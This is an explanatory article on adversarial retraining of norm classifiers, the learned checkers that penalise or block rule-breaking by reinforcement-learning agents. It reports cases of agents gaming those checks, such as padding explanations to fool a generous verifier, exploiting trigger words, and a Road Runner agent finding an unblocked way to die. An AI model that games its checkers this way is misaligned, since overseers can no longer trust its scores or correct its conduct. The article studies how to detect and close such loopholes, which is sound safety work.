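# Adversarial retraining of norm classifiers against policies that search for loopholes

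## What is a norm classifier, and why does a reward-seeking agent find its mistakes?

Adversarial retraining of norm classifiers is an AI safety technique for keeping a learning agent within rules that are hard to write down in full, such as prohibitions on stealing or deceiving a customer. It involves an agent that gets better at a task through practice and a norm classifier, a second learned model that scores how likely the agent's conduct is to break a social or safety norm. Training discourages conduct that scores high, and agents trained this way tend to end up with conduct that breaks the norm but still scores low. Adversarial retraining therefore treats the agent as an attacker. Developers collect the violations the classifier missed, label them, add them to its training data, and repeat the process.

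The agent learns through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment (the text of a game, say, or the files on a computer), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy, usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions with high reward become more frequent, regardless of why they earned it. If a delivery robot's reward is parcels per hour, a route across a flower bed that saves forty seconds counts as an improvement. The score for doing the job is called the task reward, and it doesn't reflect norms unless someone designs it to.

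Pursuing task reward can lead an agent far from decent conduct. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) examined expert walkthroughs of 25 text adventure games and found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in MACHIAVELLI, a later collection of such games, an agent trained only to earn points committed 62% more ethical violations than an agent that chose its moves at random.

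A norm classifier generalises from labelled examples, because an open-ended world offers too many ways to misbehave for designers to list them all. It takes a state, an action or a sentence describing what the agent is about to do, and outputs a score, written f below, for how likely that is to be a violation. Developers often set a threshold τ and treat any score above it as a violation. The classifier covers only what the agent must not do, unlike a reward model, a learned model that scores how good a response is and itself supplies the reward.

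### Penalty, constraint and block

The simplest way to bring the classifier into training is as a penalty. The policy then maximises the expected total of

r − λ·f

where r is the task reward and λ sets the price of a violation. Suppose lawful work earns 10 and a forbidden shortcut earns 18. With λ = 5 and a confident classifier (f = 1) the shortcut still nets 13, so the policy pays the fine and takes it. With λ = 10 it nets 8 and the policy goes back to lawful work. A shortcut with f = 0 nets 18 whatever λ is.

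A constraint replaces the penalty with a limit. The standard formal model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, specifies states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. The constrained version adds a cost f and a limit d, and the agent maximises the expected total of the reward r while keeping the expected total of f at or below d. Many algorithms solve this by adjusting the penalty weight λ during training, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it while the policy is below the limit. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a stricter method, in which the agent separately estimates future violations and future reward, minimises violations first, and uses reward only to choose among the remaining actions.

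A block applies to single actions. If f exceeds τ, the agent either cannot take the action or receives a prohibitive penalty for taking it. A learned blocker for Atari games worked this way.

All three use the same classifier score, so a violation that scores near zero incurs no penalty, uses none of the budget and triggers no block.

### From artificial consciences to language-model agents

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) uses an early norm classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip. Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so the strip already labels each action as good or bad. The classifier reached up to 90% accuracy on the comic, and 83% and 85% on two other text datasets. The researchers connected it to agents in three small text worlds built with the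 TextWorld toolkit, and used its score either to rescale the task reward or to re-rank the available actions. In one world, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and the violent route is shorter than the peaceful one. An agent trained on task reward alone came to favour violence, while the agents with rescaled reward almost always took the peaceful route.

The classifier was less reliable than that result suggests. Averaged over several phrasings, its scores for "shoot robbers", "annoy teammates" and "take money" were more normative than not, while its score for "go south" was less normative than not. Under one set of phrasings, some labels were reversed, and the agent trained on them learned a mixture of the two routes.

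Hendrycks and colleagues worked on a larger scale, annotating the source code of their 25 games, more than 400,000 lines, so that every action had a known moral label. They kept these labels for evaluation. The agent's "artificial conscience" was a language model trained on everyday moral judgements. Whenever an action's immorality score passed the threshold, the agent's estimate of its value dropped by 10, which nearly blocked the action. The average immorality score per episode, which weights each bad act by its severity, fell by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, with almost no loss of progress in the games. With the true labels in place of the classifier, it fell to 0.13, so most of the remaining immorality was due to classifier error. This is unsurprising, since the model scored 63.4% on a hard test of moral judgement. Deducting 0.5 from the reward instead was much less effective, leaving immorality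 at 1.26 even with the true labels, roughly ten times as high as with the near-block. However, these agents completed less than 4% of the games, so they were a weak test of the classifier.

In the third system, the agents developed the norm themselves. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, placed agents in shared worlds where they could punish one another with a "zapping" beam, and gave each agent a classifier that predicted which behaviour the group would punish. An agent earned a bonus for punishing in line with its own classifier and lost reward for punishing against it, so the penalty for a violation came from the other agents. Free-riding fell and collective returns rose, but the norms could be arbitrary. Some groups settled on planting blue berries, which none of their members preferred. The researchers also had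 to freeze the classifier partway through training, because returns otherwise rose early and then decayed. One explanation they offer is that once a behaviour disappears, the classifier gets no more examples of it and loses the ability to recognise it.

Those agents were small networks that learned one environment at a time. In 2026 a normative agent is more often a general-purpose language model that receives its norms as text or has to infer them from how others react. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) gave agents written rules adapted from real documents, such as Meta's advertising policies, and used another language model to judge violations. That judge agreed with a more expensive one on 81–89% of agents, and when it was wrong, it tended to miss violations. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could infer a norm. A newcomer enters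 a simulated community with one hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule, and sees who gets sanctioned. Claude Opus 5, the best model, finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. By design, a planner with no access to the rule finished every task and broke the rule every time.

Researchers still use learned classifiers alongside these models. *Reading the Room* (2026) reports that frontier models with only a memory consistently fail to learn a community's new norms, and tests add-on modules that learn to classify what the community permits. Mujtaba and colleagues steer an already trained agent with classifiers that average 88.8% accuracy and detect 89.6% of violations. When the classifiers and the original policy had equal weight, the agent's violations fell to about the level of a random player's,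 and its points fell by almost half.

### Why average accuracy does not protect

With figures like 90% or 99%, it is fair to expect that little bad behaviour will get through if the behaviour arises without regard to the classifier, but not if it comes from a policy in training.

Suppose an environment has 1,000 different violations, each of which earns more reward than any lawful alternative, and a classifier catches each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. On average it misses 10, and the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 0.99996. Once the policy finds a violation the classifier misses, no penalty offsets the higher reward, so training makes that violation more frequent until the policy commits it nearly every time. The classifier then catches almost none of the violations the agent commits, even though it still catches 99% of the original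 1,000. To have a 99% chance of missing none of them, it would need to catch each one with probability of about 0.99999.

The 0.99 here is the probability, over the randomness of training, that the classifier catches a given violation. Once training ends, each violation has a fixed verdict, so an agent can repeat one that the classifier misses without ever being penalized. If the verdict were instead drawn afresh at every attempt, the average penalty for each violation would be 99% of the full penalty, and with a large λ no violation would be worth committing.

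Experiments in a related field support this. Developers train language models against automatic checkers that mark answers right or wrong, and a wrong answer that the checker accepts is equivalent to a missed violation. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such checkers and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one study, a model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped at random on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards, though a different model collapsed at 30%. In another study, training against a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger "python" reduced the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

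To exploit a gap, the policy must also be able to reach it. In those trigger experiments, the damage tracked the product of the trigger's reward and how often the model produced the trigger before training. An agent may go an entire run without discovering a loophole that requires a long, improbable chain of actions. The chance of exploitation is therefore lower than 0.99996, the chance that a gap exists, by an amount that depends on how well the agent explores.

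The example's least realistic assumption is that errors are independent, since a classifier that misses one kind of theft will probably miss similar ones. At the same average accuracy, this clustering makes a flawless classifier somewhat more likely, but it also makes any gaps wider and easier to hit. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) isolates this effect with a checker that accepts exactly one wrong answer per question. The experimenters keep its error rate fixed and vary only how many questions share the same wrong answer, and this alone changes how much exploitation results from training.

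A classifier's error rate can also rise above what the developers first measured as an agent trains against it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak judge that agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time gave undeserved credit at a rate of about 39% at the start of training. By the end, that rate had risen by about 25 percentage points for policies of three different sizes. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for language-model agents, reports the same process in its training runs. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code in its outputs until the judge, also a language model, wrongly passed them. Adding a style check stopped this.

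### Missed violations, false alarms and loopholes

A classifier can permit something that breaks the norm, which is a missed violation, or forbid something the norm allows, which is a false alarm. If "violation" is the positive class, missed violations are false negatives and false alarms are false positives. The literature on answer checkers reverses these terms, because there a "positive" is an accepted answer.

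The two errors affect training very differently. A false alarm teaches the policy to avoid a legitimate option, which can be harmful when there are many such errors, but the agent has no incentive to look for more of them. When the classifier misses a violation that increases reward, training makes the policy more likely to repeat it. The policy can find such violations without knowing how the classifier works; as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out, repeated reward feedback is enough.

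*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures the asymmetry in a setting where the true reward could be computed exactly. A model had to explain why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request. One over-generous checker tested whether the cited reasons were sufficient, but not whether they were all relevant. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight factors when three decided the outcome. The checker's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Per unit of error, generous checkers did 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones. Generous checkers also did more damage in replication, though the size of the ratio remains uncertain. The paper also discusses a study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which errors were random, and wrongly rejecting good answers did more harm than wrongly accepting bad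 ones. The two results are compatible because a policy cannot learn to trigger a random error.

Most missed violations are harmless to training because they earn no reward. In the TextWorld experiments, the classifier missed both "annoy teammates" and "shoot robbers". Annoying teammates does not help the agent get ready for the match, but shooting robbers was on the shorter route to the reward. Only the second is a loophole, which is a missed violation that earns more task reward than lawful behaviour. Whether a missed violation is a loophole therefore depends on both the task and the classifier, so a classifier that was safe for one task can fail on another without any change to its weights.

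Some unwelcome behaviour involves no classifier error. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and illustrates it with a "vegan" Pac-Man that may eat a ghost only in self-defence, when an orange one is beside it. Since ghosts are worth points, the agent has a reason to seek out the orange ones. A classifier that applied the rule perfectly would permit this, so the remedy has to start with changing the rule.

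## How does one round of adversarial retraining work?

Changing the rule is no help when the rule is sound and the classifier has misread it, as with the bank robbers. Developers can then correct the classifier with the agent's own misconduct. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), groups such methods under the name "evaluator–policy co-evolution", because the judge and the judged change in turn. A round has six steps:

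1. Train the policy against the current classifier.
2. From the states the policy visited, select those with high task reward and a violation score below the threshold.
3. Have a labeller decide whether each selected state really breaks the norm.
4. Add the true violations to all the earlier training data, as counterexamples.
5. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged data.
6. Begin the next round, unless a stopping rule has been met.

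The labeller may be a person, a stronger model or a rule of inference, but it must add information from outside the loop. According to the survey, a judge and a policy that adapt only to each other can end up making the same errors.

### Which states to label

Let k number the rounds, so that π_k is the policy trained against the classifier f_k. The candidates for labelling are

C_k = { s visited by π_k : r(s) > b and f_k(s) ≤ τ }

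where r, f and τ are as before and b is the highest reward that the developers know an agent can earn lawfully. If there are more candidates than the labeller can handle, the natural order is by reward, since training pushes the policy hardest towards the best-paid ones.

The closest published precedent comes from robotics. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to tell from a camera image whether a robot had finished its task, and used the classifier's score as the reward. The robots learned to reach states that merely looked like success. To correct this, the system showed a person, at fixed intervals, the image that the classifier had rated most likely to be a success since the last query, and added the answer to the training data. Labeling the images the classifier was least certain about, which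 is the usual practice, worked poorly because the classifier only had to be accurate where the policy could exploit it, and a policy can gain reward only from states the classifier accepts. On the real robots, 25 to 75 labels were enough for a run of thousands of steps.

A norm classifier needs the extra condition on reward because the states with the lowest violation scores are likely to be uneventful ones, such as a robot standing still, and labelling them would teach the classifier little.

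Often nobody knows b, but a relative standard can replace it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) uses one to look for exploits of a reward model. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. A second language model then reads a sample of them, each marked as scoring above or below its group's average. It concentrates on the responses above the average because training reinforces them.

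The reward for a violation may also arrive long after the act. An agent that steals a key in step 10 and opens the safe in step 50 collects its reward in a state that shows no sign of the theft. Developers can instead select whole episodes by their total reward, but the labeller then has to find the offending step or label the whole episode a violation. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, take a middle course by cutting each episode into segments. The evaluator marks a segment unsafe if any state in it is unsafe, and every state in the segment gets that label. They show that this produces false alarms, because the classifier will label a safe state unsafe if it turns up more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Labelling states individually is the only way to rule out this error completely.

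### What each side optimises

With the classifier as a penalty, the policy in round k solves

π_k = argmax over π of E_π [ Σ_t ( r(s_t) − λ·f_k(s_t) ) ]

which is the objective from the previous section summed over the steps t of an episode; E_π is the average over episodes that policy π produces. If y(s) is the labeller's verdict, 1 for a violation and 0 for lawful conduct, the training data grow to

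D_{k+1} = D_k ∪ { (s, 1) : s in C_k and y(s) = 1 }

and the new classifier is the one that fits them best:

f_{k+1} = argmin over f of Σ over (s, y) in D_{k+1} of ℓ(f(s), y)

A common choice for the loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is −ln f(s) for a violation and −ln(1 − f(s)) for a lawful state. A violation scored at 0.3 contributes a loss of 1.20, and one scored at 0.9 contributes 0.11, so reducing the loss strongly favors raising the score of a new counterexample. Retraining raises that score by adjusting weights that also determine the scores of other states.

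Candidates that the labeller clears can also be used. Singh and colleagues' basic method adds both kinds of answer to the data. For a norm classifier, a cleared candidate is a useful example of a way to do the job that earns a high reward without breaking the norm, and its reward is a better value for b.

The two objectives are not exact opposites. The policy gains nothing from fooling the classifier unless there is task reward in it, and the classifier's loss takes no account of reward. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe a version that is a true zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The policy maximises reward under the current constraint. The constraint player then chooses the next constraint c to maximise

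(1/T) Σ_{j ≤ i} [ J(π_j, c) − J(π_E, c) ] − R(c)

where J(π, c) is the total cost that c assigns to a policy, π_E is an expert known to behave safely, T is the length of an episode and R(c) is a term that keeps the choice from swinging too far between rounds. The expert's conduct here replaces the labeller. The sum runs over every policy trained so far, so a new constraint must still penalise the tricks of round 1.

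### Five delivery routes

Suppose a delivery robot can choose among five routes. The first three break a norm, for example by crossing private gardens or a flower bed in the park. The classifier acts as a block with τ = 0.5, so the robot may take any route with a score of 0.5 or less. The developers have only watched a human courier take route 5, which earns 4, so b = 4.

| Route | Task reward | Breaks the norm | Score at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
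|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 9 | yes | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 8 | yes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 6 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In round 1 the classifier blocks route 1, and the policy settles on route 2, which has the highest reward of the remaining routes. Route 2 becomes a candidate because its reward of 9 exceeds b and its score of 0.3 is below the threshold. The labeller confirms the violation, and retraining raises the route's score to 0.9.

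In round 2 the policy moves to route 3, which earns 8, and the labeller confirms this violation too. Route 3 crosses the flower bed and route 4 follows the paved path beside it, but the classifier treats them similarly. Retraining therefore raises the score for route 4 to 0.6 as well as raising the score for route 3 to 0.8.

In round 3 only route 5 is open. The robot takes it and earns 4, which is no more than b. There are no candidates, so the loop stops.

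The robot no longer breaks the norm, but it earns 4 when it could lawfully earn 6. The loop cannot correct this mistake because it searches only for violations that the classifier permits. The robot cannot take route 4, so the route never appears among the visited states, and even if it did, its score of 0.6 would exclude it from selection. The classifier labels four of the five routes correctly both before and after the second retraining, but its one error has changed from a missed violation to a false alarm. The drop to 4 would have alerted the developers if they had known that a lawful route could earn 6.

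A penalty can produce a worse result. With λ = 5 and the same scores, the robot again takes route 2 and then route 3. In round 3 the net rewards of the five routes are 5.5, 4.5, 4, 3 and 3.5, so it takes route 1, a violation that the classifier detected from the beginning. The selection rule skips route 1 because its score is above the threshold, so the loop stops while the robot is still breaking the norm on every trip. More counterexamples cannot fix this, because route 1 is already classified correctly and the penalty is too low. Developers who use a penalty therefore have to count all violations at the end of a round, including those the classifier detected.

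### Design choices

The steps leave several questions open, and most of the evidence on these questions comes from reward models. The most direct evidence is in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against a reward model fitted to people's preferences, and the iterated form refits the reward model to the latest policy's outputs. The researchers ran four rounds with small models, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure true quality. They collected preferences on the policy's outputs without singling out exploits, so their results apply to norm classifiers only by analogy.

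Training on the preferences from every round worked best. Using only the newest preferences, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, was less effective but still clearly beat a single round. Keeping all the data means that training takes more compute each round. But without old counterexamples, a norm classifier may forget violations that the policy has abandoned, as may have happened in the experiments of Vinitsky and colleagues.

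**The policy.** Chirra and colleagues continue training the old policy, which saves computing time. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, restarting from the original model in each round was the most robust option. Policies that carried on from the previous round had trouble unlearning what a faulty reward model had taught them. They went wrong again in round 2 and never recovered, and their average true reward did not rise above zero in rounds 3 and 4. This was partly because long training had narrowed the range of things they tried. That is a second drawback for adversarial retraining, because a policy that explores less is also worse at finding loopholes. The drawback of restarting is that each policy has only one round of training in which to improve.

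Developers can fine-tune the old classifier, as Singh and colleagues do, or train a new one from the same starting point in every round, as Wolf and colleagues do. None of these studies compares the two on a neural norm classifier. The only reported failure is in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023), which used a decision tree as its reward model. At first, each update grew the tree from its previous state. This locked in poor early solutions, so the researchers switched to growing the tree afresh. Neural networks can revise their early decisions more easily than trees can, so this is weak evidence for training a neural classifier afresh. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoid the choice in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They freeze the reward model while one policy searches it for weaknesses, and train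 a separate "auditor" to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. The auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious responses when the real policy trains.

**When to collect.** Collecting examples only after the policy finishes training captures the loopholes it settled on, but wastes whole runs when the classifier has an obvious hole. Collecting throughout training catches loopholes sooner, along with lawful behaviour that the policy tried and dropped. In the delivery example, this could have kept the classifier from wrongly flagging route 4. The robot would probably have tried that route while exploring in round 1, and the labeller would have cleared it, so the classifier would have had a lawful example before it was trained on route 3. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an intermediate schedule,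 with data and models updated roughly weekly.

Baldo and colleagues take continuous collection furthest, with a method that does not retrain the reward model. Every five training steps, a second language model may write one new penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to favour, such as opening a reply to a patient with "Okay". A judge applies the active penalties to every response, and a penalty lapses when the policy no longer triggers it. They also tried retraining. From the exploits found in one run, they built about 15,000 pairs, each matching a good response with one that showed a known exploit, and added these to the reward model's original 30,000 or so. When they trained a policy against the new model, its score again kept rising while an independent benchmark first improved and then declined, but the exploits were mostly different. The reward model's accuracy on its test set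 barely moved, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so test accuracy did not reflect the change in its weaknesses. They retrained only once, so the result does not show what further rounds would have done.

### When to stop

The obvious rule is to stop when a round produces no counterexample. Singh and colleagues stop when training converges or the budget for labels or robot time runs out. Kim and colleagues run a fixed number of rounds and keep the constraint that did best on validation data, which may not be the last. This makes sense if later rounds can add false alarms, as round 2 did in the delivery example. Wolf and colleagues saw most of the gain within three rounds, but some exploitation remained after the fourth.

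Chirra and colleagues' system sends an episode to the evaluator only if it contains enough states unlike any already labelled, so queries taper off without intervention as the policy settles. This took about 1,950 queries on average and outperformed random and uncertainty-based selection with a budget of 2,000. The rule depends on how coarsely the system groups similar states. If the system groups a violation with lawful states that the evaluator has already seen, it may never send that violation to the evaluator. None of these rules proves that no loopholes are left.

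### How far anyone has run the full loop

No published study appears to have run all six steps on a classifier of social norms. The norm classifiers in the previous section mostly stayed fixed while they guided an agent, as in Al Nahian and colleagues' experiments and the Jiminy Cricket games. In Alcaraz's proposed system, a symbolic reasoning engine decides whether a norm applies, so there is no neural classifier to retrain. Vinitsky and colleagues come closer, because their classifiers learned while the agents did. Whenever one agent was in range to zap another, its decision to zap or hold back became a public label of disapproval or approval. But the labels covered whatever the agents happened to do, and no step picked out violations that earned reward and that a classifier had missed.

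The closest complete example of this loop is a language-model experiment. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a "cost model" to judge whether a response was harmful in any of 14 categories. Most cover topics such as violence or drugs, but one covers non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating. In each of three rounds, crowdworkers labelled responses from the latest policy. The researchers trained a cost model on the labels, then trained the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its expected cost under a limit. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that people judged harmful fell from 53.08% for the original model to 2.45%.

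This large improvement cannot be credited to retraining alone, because Dai and colleagues compared their method with other ways of training, not with three rounds against an unchanged cost model. The crowdworkers also labelled responses of every kind, and people carried out part of the attack. The cost model's accuracy at telling safe from unsafe responses was 95.62% in the first round, 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third, perhaps because the later responses were harder to judge once the blatant cases had gone. Another result is relevant to plain norm classifiers. The cost model had also learned from rankings of which of two responses was more harmful, and when Dai and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less.

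Other related studies test the loop on simpler judgements. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a robot trained against a fixed success classifier failed every time at three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and shelving a book. When the system queried a person and retrained the classifier, the robot succeeded in 60%, 100% and 0% of trials, respectively. It reached 100% on all three only when the system also treated every state the robot visited as a failure unless a person had said otherwise. Chirra and colleagues applied the loop to physical safety, using simulated robots that had to respect limits on position and speed or avoid obstacles. In 7 of 11 environments, their agents came within about 80% of the best run by an agent given the true safety rule. A script supplied the labels using that rule, so they contained no errors.

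It is uncertain whether this success would carry over to social norms. A speed limit depends on one measurable quantity, so a few counterexamples can be enough to teach a classifier where the limit lies. Deception can't be defined by a threshold like this, and a classifier that has learned to spot one form of it may be no better at spotting another. Researchers could test this directly in the Jiminy Cricket games by using the games' moral labels in place of the labeller in step 3 and counting how many violations of each kind remain after each round.

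## Who decides whether a state the agent found breaks the norm?

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a moral label for every action in the Jiminy Cricket games. Few other environments have such labels, so a person, a model or a rule has to judge the states the policy finds. Retraining can teach the classifier only what that judge's labels contain, and if each round takes months of human work, there will be few rounds.

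### A person at the controls

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) placed a person between a learning agent and an Atari game. At every step, the person saw the screen and the action the agent was about to take. If the action was unacceptable, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The system stored each screen, action and verdict. After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's verdicts. The Blocker then screened the agent's actions for another 12 to 24 hours of training.

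Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose one event in each game to treat as a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. An agent can avoid each event at the last moment, so the overseer did not need to be good at the games. The researchers started with a very low blocking threshold, which causes many false alarms, and raised it until the agent could learn to play.

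In Pong and Space Invaders, the guarded agents caused no catastrophes and still played well, while agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt by other agents, including an agent that the researchers had earlier rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Agents trained with a large penalty but no block kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. A classifier that guards an agent therefore has to stay in place after the agent seems to have learned the norm.

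Road Runner was harder because the agent could raise its score by dying, which was the catastrophe the Blocker was meant to prevent. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the unfamiliar second level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of dying, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably allowed this because the corner looks unlike the rest of the screen. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. An even earlier Blocker had failed against different tricks.

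The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

This is close to one round of adversarial retraining. The agent's exploit alerted the researchers to a fault, but they describe fixing it by correcting old labels, not by adding the new exploit as a counterexample. The result is therefore better evidence about label errors than about counterexamples. A person who knew the rule and watched every frame still made enough mistakes to matter. The result comes from a single retraining, so part of the improvement may be luck. The team looked for mistakes partly by checking frames where the trained Blocker disagreed with the recorded label, which takes far less time than reviewing every frame.

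### What human labelling costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to look at for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours.

The figure was this low because an untrained agent often enters the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with such an agent, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the character can fall off ledges in many rooms, they estimate that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. Overseeing that would take a person at least a year.

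Adversarial retraining reduces ρ, the largest term in this product. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes, and a policy that searches for loopholes is such an agent. The labeller also sees only the candidate violations. If one candidate in ten is a real violation, ρ is 10, and finding 120 violations takes 16 minutes of labelling at the Pong speed.

That speed is unrealistic for social norms, though. Anyone can see at a glance where a paddle is, but if judging whether an agent deceived a customer takes five minutes of reading correspondence, reviewing the same 1,200 candidates takes 100 hours. A policy that has settled on one trick will also produce many near-copies of it, so 120 examples may include far fewer than 120 distinct cases.

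### Counting every visited state as a failure

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) used no labeller in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*. Their method, VICE, teaches a simulated robot to reach a goal. The user supplies examples of success, such as images of the finished task, and the system treats every state the policy visits as a failure. "Positive" means success here, as it does for answer checkers, so a false positive corresponds to a missed violation in a norm classifier.

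The classifier is known as a discriminator, since it learns to tell two sources of data apart. It has the form

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / ( p(s, a) + π(a|s) )

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. The system knows this probability and learns only p, which is large when a state and action resemble the examples of success. Training pushes D towards 1 on the user's examples and towards 0 on the policy's own behaviour. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p − log π. The policy therefore earns more in states that look like success, and a bonus for actions it rarely takes, which keeps it exploring.

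Suppose the robot finds an arm position that the classifier mistakes for a finished task. The policy keeps returning to that position because it is rewarded there, and each visit adds another example of failure to the classifier's training data. Training on these examples lowers p, the classifier's estimated probability of success, until the position no longer gives a high reward. This removes the exploit without anyone having to notice it.

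VICE beat a fixed classifier on all three tasks. The fixed classifier had learned to tell success from the states a random policy visits. Averaged over five runs, the final distance to the goal was 0.35 with the fixed classifier and 0.20 with VICE for a point moving through a maze, and 0.25 and 0.09 for an arm pushing an object. A four-legged robot that had to crawl three metres ended 2.71 from its goal with the fixed classifier and 0.64 with VICE. These runs used between 500 and 10,000 examples of success, many more than a person would want to provide.

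The rule breaks down when the policy starts to behave well. For a plain discriminator trained on equal amounts of data from both sources, the best-fitting score for a state is

g / (g + v)

where g is the state's share of the success examples and v is its share of the policy's visits. A false success that never occurs in the examples has g = 0, so its score falls to zero once the policy visits it. But if the policy learns to succeed exactly as the examples do, g equals v everywhere and every state scores 0.5. Half the training data then consists of successes that carry the label "failure".

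Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, examined this flaw in a closely related method that learns from full demonstrations by an expert. As the policy improves, training pushes the discriminator to use any feature that still separates the policy's behaviour from the expert's demonstrations, such as the lighting, even if it has nothing to do with the task. In a test with a simulated arm that had to lift an object, the discriminator still recognised the demonstrations it was trained on, but its scores for other demonstrations by the same expert fell over time.

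Their remedy is to treat the policy's states as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Let η be the share of successes in that mixture, and let L(X) be the average loss from labelling every state in a set X a failure. Then

(1 − η) · L(failures) = L(visited states) − η · L(successes)

Training requires the quantity on the left, which cannot be computed directly because nobody knows which visited states are failures. Both terms on the right are available, since the known examples stand in for the successes. With this correction, the discriminator recognised all the held-out demonstrations throughout training, and the arm came close to the expert's performance.

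The weak point is that the designers have to guess η. Xu and Denil's discriminator classed everything as a failure when they set η too low and everything as a success when they set it too high. They also kept η fixed, although the true share of successes rises as the policy improves. For a norm classifier, η would be the share of lawful states among those the policy visits, so too low a guess would produce false alarms and too high a guess would lead to missed violations.

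Without correction, the rule works much less well for norms than for robot tasks. A robot learning to shelve a book fails almost all the time, so "failure" is usually the right label, but an agent in a social setting complies with norms most of the time. Even in the Pong experiment, where the untrained agent was careless, labelling every observation as a violation would have been wrong for 165 of every 166. Demonstrations of good conduct would offset these wrong labels, but only for the conduct they contain.

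A narrower version would count only the candidates as violations, on the principle that a reward above anything known to be lawful is suspicious. In the delivery example, this rule correctly counts routes 2 and 3 as violations. It would also count route 4, the lawful path through the park, because that route earns 6 and the developers' best known lawful route earns 4. Only a labeller with other information can distinguish the agent's legitimate discoveries from its loopholes.

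### Asking about the states the classifier approves most

Singh and colleagues had a person judge states but limited the number of questions. Their system, RAQ (reinforcement learning with active queries), asks the person only about the states that its success classifier rates highest.

The usual practice of asking about the cases where the classifier is least certain would miss an exploit, because the policy is trained to reach states with high scores, and the classifier is confident about those. Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is highest, at 1 bit, when the classifier gives a state a probability of 0.5. An exploited state with a probability of 0.98 has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, so it comes near the bottom of a list ranked by uncertainty.

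Singh and colleagues add a second reason. Failures are common, and many uncertain states turn out to be ordinary failures, so labelling them wastes the person's time.

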